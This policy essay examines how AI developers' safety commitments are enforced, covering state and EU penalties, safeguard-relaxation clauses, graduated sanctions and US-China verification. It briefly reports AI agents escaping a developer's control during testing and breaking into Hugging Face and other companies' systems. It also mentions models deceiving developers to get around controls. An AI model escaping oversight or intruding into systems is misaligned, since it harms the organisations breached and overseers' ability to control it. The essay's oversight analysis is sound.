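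Peer groups have done worse without such support. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, with no outside inspections or real penalties at first. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it. The White House accord provides for auditors, but it is otherwise closer to the early chemical code than to the nuclear institute.

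Peer monitoring can also make collusion easier. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to act while dealers on the stock market it was supposed to police coordinated their price quotes in ways that harmed customers. AI developers that agreed to slow down could similarly use a delay to avoid the expense of competing while calling it a safety measure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that keeps every developer in place benefits whichever one is ahead. Amodei's fears may still be sincere, but this is a good reason for someone other than the developers to set the pace.

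Smaller companies have a different complaint, which is that compliance takes a larger share of their revenue. If meeting a standard costs $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05 percent of it, while one with revenue of $50 million spends 20 percent. Large developers that write the standard have little reason to make it cheaper. California deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The exemption is reasonable while only rich companies can train the most dangerous models, but it will become less safe as training costs fall.

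Rules that bind only a few large companies can also shift risky work to other companies. In Uganda, villagers who knew which paths the monitors walked seem to have cut wood elsewhere. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have not signed the accord, and a researcher or customer who finds a signatory too careful can go to one of them. Musk's proposal would have included some of the Chinese companies, but the secrecy that keeps OpenAI's engineers out of Anthropic would be even harder to overcome between companies whose governments are also rivals.

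## What happens when an AI developer breaks a commitment?

The White House accord sets no penalty for a developer that breaks its promises. Laws now in force in California and the European Union do, as do laws in New York and Illinois that take effect in January 2027.

### The penalties on the books

California's SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer is liable if it departs from its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about its risks. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and does not rise for repeat offenders. Only the state's attorney general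 can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act penalises nearly the same conduct. The limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). An amendment cut these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two limits and also penalises a developer that skips the yearly independent audit required from 2028. The state's emergency agency can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement, after a hearing but without going to court.

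Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and hear the provider's side. It considers the gravity and duration of the infringement, but the act sets no fixed increase for a second offence.

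| Law | Largest penalty | Higher for repeat offences? | Who imposes it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | A court, if the attorney general sues | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | A court, if the attorney general sues | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | A court, if the attorney general sues | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
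| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | No fixed increase | The European Commission | Fines since August 2026 |

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of the four.

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in about ten minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its largest fine, $1 million, is a thousandth of that dollar threshold.

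Small fines were enough in Castellón, but detection there was frequent, and the Japanese villages could resort to banishment. The American laws also start with a small fine but lack frequent detection, and in New York and Illinois the penalties stop rising after the second step.

### Rules that each company writes for itself

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be out of date, and the companies have most of the expertise. The state therefore lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

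Ostrom's users also wrote their own rules, but they wrote them together, so each was limited to what the others would accept. Under SB 53, each company writes its own rules and can change them alone, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises an outside test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a developer that promises only "appropriate" testing can skip the same test with little risk. The company that promises most is therefore the easiest to fine, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

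### Leniency for signatories in Europe

The EU has built more leniency into its system. Developers' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this grace period as time for companies to work with the regulator.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, and signatories get further leniency. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if signatories did not carry out the whole code immediately after signing, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, would not necessarily treat them as having broken it. It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them comply. Companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission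 also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

This resembles Harrington's lenient and strict groups of firms, except that the AI Office initially sorts companies by whether they signed, not by what inspectors find. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory can withdraw at any time. Signing is weak evidence of good conduct, so lighter treatment makes sense only if signatories lose that treatment when they break the code.

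The Commission has so far used only its mildest powers. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

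By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from campaigners and researchers urging the Commission to go further, first with evaluations and then with fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. A harder problem, raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

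### How well companies kept earlier promises

Before these laws, a broken promise usually brought a company some bad press. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Less than a year later it dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving that share.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect them from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. On securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores measure what companies had disclosed,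 so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero. But users of a commons would have the same difficulty, since they can rely only on compliance they can see.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The index grades a company's safety practices, not whether it keeps its commitments, so a company that has made no commitments can still fail.

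### The first allegations under SB 53

A more recent check concerns promises with legal force. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, which committed it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

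OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the break-in had just illustrated.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework, with the results, by the time it releases a model. OpenAI may have broken this requirement if it assigned tiers and kept them private, or failed to follow its framework if it assigned none. Its best defence is probably that the older assessments amount to the same thing. Even if a court counted each of the four missing tiers on each of the three releases as a separate violation, it could impose a penalty of at most $12 million, about two hours of revenue at $50 billion a year.

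California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pursued a different complaint. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, he told an interviewer that his team was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI. His central allegation is that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and called it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a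 ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Whether the case succeeds or fails, it may not settle the dispute over risk tiers.

In a public nuisance case, a court can order a company to stop the harm or pay to repair it. In 2019, three paint makers agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. SB 53 does not bar such claims, so a developer in California faces unpredictable liability in addition to the law's small penalty.

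The incident also showed a gap in the duty to report. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" mostly means one that kills or injures someone or causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify, even though near misses like this are among the most useful incidents for a monitor to learn about.

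### Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards

Developers have also told one another in advance what they may do if a rival is careless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit clause. If another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

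Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do little good unless every developer adopts them, and says the company's own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a footnote, similar to OpenAI's clause, that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic went further and gave up its general promise not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding set of measures that it recommends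 to everyone. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

All of these are contingent commitments, like those of Ostrom's users, but they differ in two ways. First, they lapse more easily. Ostrom's users kept the rules as long as most others did, whereas OpenAI's clause applies as soon as one rival goes ahead. If each of eight developers independently has a 10 percent chance of carelessly releasing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 57 percent, while the chance that most do is about 0.04 percent.

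The second difference is that a village fines the thief, whereas a developer using such a clause responds to a breach by complying less itself. Suppose all eight developers have safeguards worth 80 on some scale and one cuts its own to 30. The average falls to 74. If the other seven then use a clause like OpenAI's to cut theirs to 31, just above the offender's, the average falls to 31. The public loses most of its protection, while the offender keeps the money it saved and loses only its lead. This response is much closer to a trigger strategy than to a graduated sanction.

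A trigger strategy can still deter, because a developer that expects its rivals to follow has less to gain by breaking the commitment first. If being alone on the market is worth $100 million a month, the developer gains $600 million when its rivals take six months to respond and about $25 million when they take a week. But a quick response leaves no time for the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI promises, and a mistaken response would lower safeguards when nobody had cheated. In Green and Porter's model, price wars end after a fixed time, but OpenAI's clause sets no date for restoring the safeguards.

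The companies defend the clause by saying they do not intend it as a punishment. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, a careful company that refuses the same request prevents little harm and may lose customers to the careless one. This is a good argument about misuse by outsiders, who need only one careless supplier, but not about accidents, because each careless laboratory adds its own risk. If each unsafe laboratory has a 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of eight does so is about 15 percent a year. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards against accidents, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

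SB 53 does little to restrain any of this. The law makes a developer follow its own framework, so if the framework contains such a clause, the developer can relax its safeguards under that clause and still comply. Anthropic's old footnote had the most promising response to a careless rival, which was to ask someone with the power to penalise the rival to do so.

### Should a developer get a second chance?

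Ostrom's reason for leniency applies to much of what developers get wrong. A safety team can misread an ambiguous rule, file a report late or discover that a test did not measure what they thought it did. Such lapses are usually small and can be put right, so a light first penalty is best, and heavy punishment teaches staff to write less down. Some of the laws allow for such lapses. The EU fines only intentional or negligent infringements, and California's SB 53 excuses an inaccurate statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. But SB 53's exception covers only statements, so a company that reports an incident late by honest mistake has no such defence.

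American aviation has gone further. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA generally escapes a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the regulator had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The regulator learns about errors it would otherwise miss, and the five-year condition stops repeat offenders from using reports to avoid punishment.

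Other breaches are too dangerous to allow a second chance. If a company hides the fact that a model has escaped its controls, or releases one that can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm may be permanent. If the damage exceeds everything the company owns, no later fine could be large enough to deter the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued for reasons like these that transparency laws, which Anthropic had supported, were no longer enough. He compared frontier models to airliners and wanted independent testing before release, with a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. He also wanted protections against political favouritism, since an official could use that power against a company he dislikes.

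A regulator can stop something dangerous quickly and still punish the company leniently. It could suspend a risky model at once and decide on a penalty, if any, after hearing the company's side, much as the Japanese detectives confiscated an offender's tools first and settled the fine afterwards.

However, a suspension is always expensive, and the prospect of one may persuade a company to hide its mistakes. Suppose a company earning $50 billion a year finds a serious flaw that someone else has a 20 percent chance of finding. A week's halt on all its products would cost about $960 million. If the halt is a week whether the company reports the flaw or is caught, staying silent costs about $190 million on average, so it stays silent. If companies that report their own flaws get only a one-day halt, reporting costs about $140 million, which is less than the average cost of silence. The regulator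 could extend the halt if the flaw took longer to fix, but the company would have to trust it not to do so without good reason.

### An example ladder

The table below gives an example of graduated responses to a broken commitment, from a private notice to a halt on deployment, and shows who could impose each one in December 2026.

| Step | Response | Who has the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A private notice, with a deadline for putting things right | Evaluators inside the company, attorneys general, the European Commission |
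| 2 | A formal demand for documents | California's attorney general, by subpoena; the European Commission |
| 3 | A published finding that the developer broke its commitment | Evaluators, within the limits of their agreements; from 2028, the auditors that Illinois requires |
| 4 | Closer inspection, including tests of the model | The European Commission; evaluators, if the developer agrees |
| 5 | A fine of up to $1 million | A California court; New York and Illinois courts from 2027 |
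| 6 | A larger fine | New York and Illinois courts from 2027, up to $3 million for repeat violations; the European Commission, up to 3 percent of turnover |
| 7 | An order to add safeguards | The European Commission; an American court, under general laws such as public nuisance |
| 8 | A halt on deployment | The European Commission, within the EU; an American court might order one under general law |

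The first sanction should depend on how serious the breach is. A developer that files an incident report two weeks late could receive a notice, which the regulator could disregard after two clean years. If the developer is late again within that time, the regulator would publish a finding and then seek a fine. If a developer lied to its evaluators about a model's escape, the regulator would start with closer inspection and an order to add safeguards, or go straight to ordering a halt if the model was still dangerous.

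The table does not list rival developers. They can complain to a regulator, but an agreement among them to cut off a violator would look like a group boycott, which is suspect under antitrust law. The accord's board committees could discipline their own companies' executives, though nothing obliges them to.

The existing powers in the table are also uneven. In the United States, none of the three state laws provides any step between a $3 million fine and a lawsuit under some other law, which may take years. Amodei's proposal would add the top step but not the ones below it. The Commission has nearly every step, including the power to inspect models and order changes (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But it can restrict, withdraw or recall models only on the European market, so a developer that lost that market could keep training the same model in California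 and using it internally.

Developers may also doubt that the Commission would ever take the top step of removing a model, since that would hurt the European hospitals and businesses that rely on it as well as the developer. The Commission could make the threat easier to believe by first imposing a partial halt, such as stopping sales to new customers or making the company switch off the feature at fault.

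## How can states check one another on AI, and what follows a breach?

The European Commission can fine a company that sells AI in Europe, but nobody can fine the United States or China, where companies train most of the leading models. If the two governments agreed to limit AI, each would have to check on the other and decide for itself how to respond to a breach. Governments have done both before, over tariffs, pollution and missiles, and scholars disagree about what to learn from those cases.

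### Why states keep treaties

Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case for treating breaches leniently in *On Compliance*. They argued that governments usually keep their treaties. Following a rule already adopted saves effort, governments accept rules because the bargain suits them, and officials feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody could prove with statistics that governments usually comply. For example, there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against the fact that it had never violated the borders of Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia.

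Chayes and Chayes thought that states seldom broke treaties deliberately. Treaty language is often vague, so two governments can read it differently in good faith. Some governments lack the means to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent has to write regulations and enforce them on power stations and drivers, which even rich countries find hard. Such changes take years, so a state can be behind schedule without having given up. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use against states like these. They therefore wanted treaties to aim for an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as Ostrom's villagers did.

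Their clearest example of a violation suggests that leniency has limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which it could barely justify under the treaty, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier lack of a US reaction had encouraged it.

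Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued instead that the compliance record is good because most treaties require little. They imagined a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and in a district that has cut nothing. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states avoid treaties that they expect to break.

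Downs and colleagues called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a fixed number of rounds. The threat of abandoning it for two rounds is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of ending it permanently sustains a cut of only about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts get deeper.

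The history of trade fits this model. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) authorised retaliation against a violator only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they made authorisation almost automatic under GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO).

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits less well. It contained no penalties, yet the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of weapons under it. Downs and colleagues suggested that such treaties may only look deep, because the political system that built the Soviet missiles later disappeared. But the Soviet Union signed this one four years before it dissolved. A better explanation may be that close monitoring took the place of some penalties, since each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

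### The Montreal Protocol's ladder

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the treaty procedure closest to graduated sanctions. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Annex IV* lets a country report another if it has evidence, and lets the treaty's secretariat take up a case when a country's data look wrong. A country that has tried in good faith to comply and failed can also report itself.

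An accused country normally has three months to reply. The case then goes to a committee of ten countries. All the parties elect its members from different regions for two-year terms. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and it must look for an "amicable solution". A country involved in a case cannot help write the committee's recommendation, even if it sits on the committee. The parties as a whole then decide what to do.

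They can choose from a list of measures in UNEP's *Annex V*, none of which is a fine. The list begins with help, such as money, training or technology, and continues with a formal caution. The last step is to suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the chemicals or receive funds.

The procedure had its first big test in 1995, when Russia told the other parties that it could not stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, by the 1996 deadline. The parties supported international aid for Russia but wanted more data from it and limits on its exports, to which Russia objected. The main international fund for this aid tied its payments to Russia's cooperation with the committee. Donor governments later paid to close the Russian factories, which stopped production in 2000, almost five years late.

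In a much smaller recent case, Israel reported itself in 2025 for exceeding its limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons. UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* records that it used 4.33 tonnes in 2024, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, against a limit of 1.6 tonnes. The committee noted Israel's explanation and its work on a plan to return to compliance. A country that expected an immediate penalty would have had more reason to hide the figure.

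Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol had changed countries' behavior much. They cited research suggesting that countries had made most of their early cuts in CFCs before they ratified it, and that producers were willing to make them anyway. If so, the protocol's compliance procedure has mostly dealt with states that wanted to comply. Russia is a partial exception, since its factories still had customers and it complied only after others had paid.

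The treaty's nearest thing to a dispute with a great power never went through the formal steps. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although every country said it had stopped production. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government at first said it had found only small illegal producers, but it tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply. The parties imposed no penalty. Scientists could detect this violation from outside China because the gas spreads through the air, whereas an illegal AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

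### When inspection reveals too much

Without an equivalent of the air samples, a state has to let inspectors in, and they see more than they need to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating without giving the other side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

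Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating can reveal too much military information for an agreement to work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught, so it keeps the agreement if inspectors have at least a 25 percent chance of catching it. Suppose also that every 10 percentage points of detection give the inspecting side military information worth 2, and that this side would break the agreement to exploit information worth more than 4. The inspected state is then safe only if the chance of detection is 20 percent or less, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

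Either of two changes could fix it. If satellites alone gave a 15 percent chance of detection, inspectors would need to add only 10 percentage points, which would reveal information worth 2. Or if inspectors used methods that revealed half as much, any chance of detection between 25 and 40 percent would work.

Coe and Vaynman found the problem in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had little to hide, but the inspectors could never reassure the world of that, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without inspections.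 The great powers did limit large warships, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to spies being able to check them.

The warship limits were less successful than this suggests. According to the research that Downs and colleagues cite, Japan broke them systematically and the United States failed to detect most of the violations. Even the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000. The agreement was possible because it needed no inspectors, but spying alone did not keep states within its limits.

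Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could count from outside. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks. The Soviet government had offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted seven. Both countries kept testing underground for almost 30 years.

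AI could make the conflict between inspection and secrecy worse. Inspectors can count missiles without being able to take any, but an inspector with full access to a data centre might be able to copy the model or learn how its developer trained it.

Lawfare describes computing techniques that may help. They let one party run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to another that the result is genuine. The other party sees only the result. China could in principle show that a model had passed an agreed safety test without handing over the model. As with the second change in the example, inspectors would learn less that they could exploit but would have the same chance of catching a violation.

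### What inspectors could see

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is easiest where AI depends on large physical objects. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for months have to confirm both that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is and that the state has no other computing on that scale.

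Chips and large data centres are the most visible part of AI development. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, and the data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart thought tracking chips from the factory was more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

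Inspectors could check for banned training runs by accounting for how a data centre's chips were used. Suppose an agreement bans any run that takes more than 5 million chip-hours, and a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days, it has 21.6 million chip-hours available. If inspectors confirm that 18 million went on permitted work, the remaining 3.6 million are too few for a banned run, but if they confirm only 15 million, the remaining 6.6 million are enough. To confirm the work, they might repeat a sample of it on other machines, but both governments would have to trust those machines with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart said this would be difficult.

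States could also test a finished model. They would then have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, perhaps with chips that run only software both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubted that today's chips could withstand tampering by a determined state. The tests are also immature, so a model could pass and still be dangerous.

Better algorithms are much harder to see, because a new method can exist in a few people's heads. They also weaken limits on computing, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit. If new methods cut the chip-hours needed to train a given model to a third, a run of 5 million chip-hours next year can match one of 15 million today. Small sites are also a problem, because developers are getting better at training one model across several places, and inspectors cannot visit every room with a few hundred chips. Watching how a government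 or company uses a model internally is harder still, since inspectors would have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggested using strong security to keep the model inside one data centre and watching that building closely.

Even perfect checks would not show that the rule itself was good. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Baker and colleagues similarly noted that inspectors might prove that an AI model stayed below a limit on computing without anyone knowing whether the limit made it safe.

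### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks. Any one of them, if complete, could verify an agreement on its own, and using all six would compensate for failures in individual layers.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Keep a record of what each chip does, for inspectors to check confidentially | Simple versions are common, but ones that rival states could rely on need more research | Each side must trust how the other's suppliers made the chips |
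| Devices on the links between chips | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development and testing, though engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The best versions need new hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs new sensors and secure places to analyse the readings | Several technical problems are unsolved |
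| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | Could start now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's consent | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. Very few insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The technical layers could reveal more in the long run, but Baker and colleagues thought a determined state could probably evade them until engineers made substantial progress.

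Other assessments differ mainly in tone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, was more hopeful than Scher and Thiergart. It found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with serious effort, could check AI work in data centres within a few years. Scher and Thiergart thought most methods needed years of research first, although physical access could often take their place. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, still described the methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. It grouped the methods by whether they rely on oversight, technical proof or the computing infrastructure itself. It is encouraging that researchers from both countries agreed on such a list, but none of them can commit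 a government.

Several layers of monitoring catch more violations than one, but they also raise more false alarms. If each of six independent layers has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation and a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, accusing a state on any single signal catches 88 percent of violations but wrongly accuses an innocent state in 26 percent of years. Requiring signals from two layers catches 58 percent and wrongly accuses in about 3 percent. The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on how much more likely a state is to be accused if it commits a violation than if it doesn't, and that difference falls only from 62 percentage points to 55. Requiring a second signal therefore weakens deterrence only slightly and avoids most false accusations.

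A state under inspection can also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggested that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Everyone can see that a state has kept inspectors out of a building, even though the inspectors may be unable to tell what happened inside.

Baker and colleagues warned that inspection could leak secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power in whoever controls it. If the devices that monitor chips could also switch them off, one government might use them against another, so the group wanted several parties to approve any shutdown.

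### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to be inspected. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance on whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable. He told an interviewer that he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. His position is like that of an irrigator who would wait his turn if he could see that the others were waiting for theirs.

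Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the plan for official AI safety talks among the summit's most important results, but Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

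Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that Xi's subsequent visit to Washington ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two governments did publish matching statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", due to meet by November. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

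The two leaders met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how this would work.

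None of these published texts provides for any checking. The September statements provide for talks and incident reporting, and the November promises are too vague to establish what would break them. The military promise would also be among the hardest to verify. To confirm that an officer approved a strike and did more than press a button when prompted by the software, inspectors would need to see inside the command systems that both armies guard most closely.

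The incident channel could still be useful. AI agents have already escaped an American company's control and broken into other companies' systems. If something similar hit a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But each government decides what to report. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, stressed that self-reporting by AI developers cannot replace outside oversight, and the same is true of self-reporting by governments.

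The talks could also prepare for stronger measures. IFP, an American think tank, recommended using the talks to develop verification measures jointly. It cited a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

### Which agreement comes first

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has ranked possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach, ABC News reported. He thought the easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree that each country would test its models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped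 the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other.

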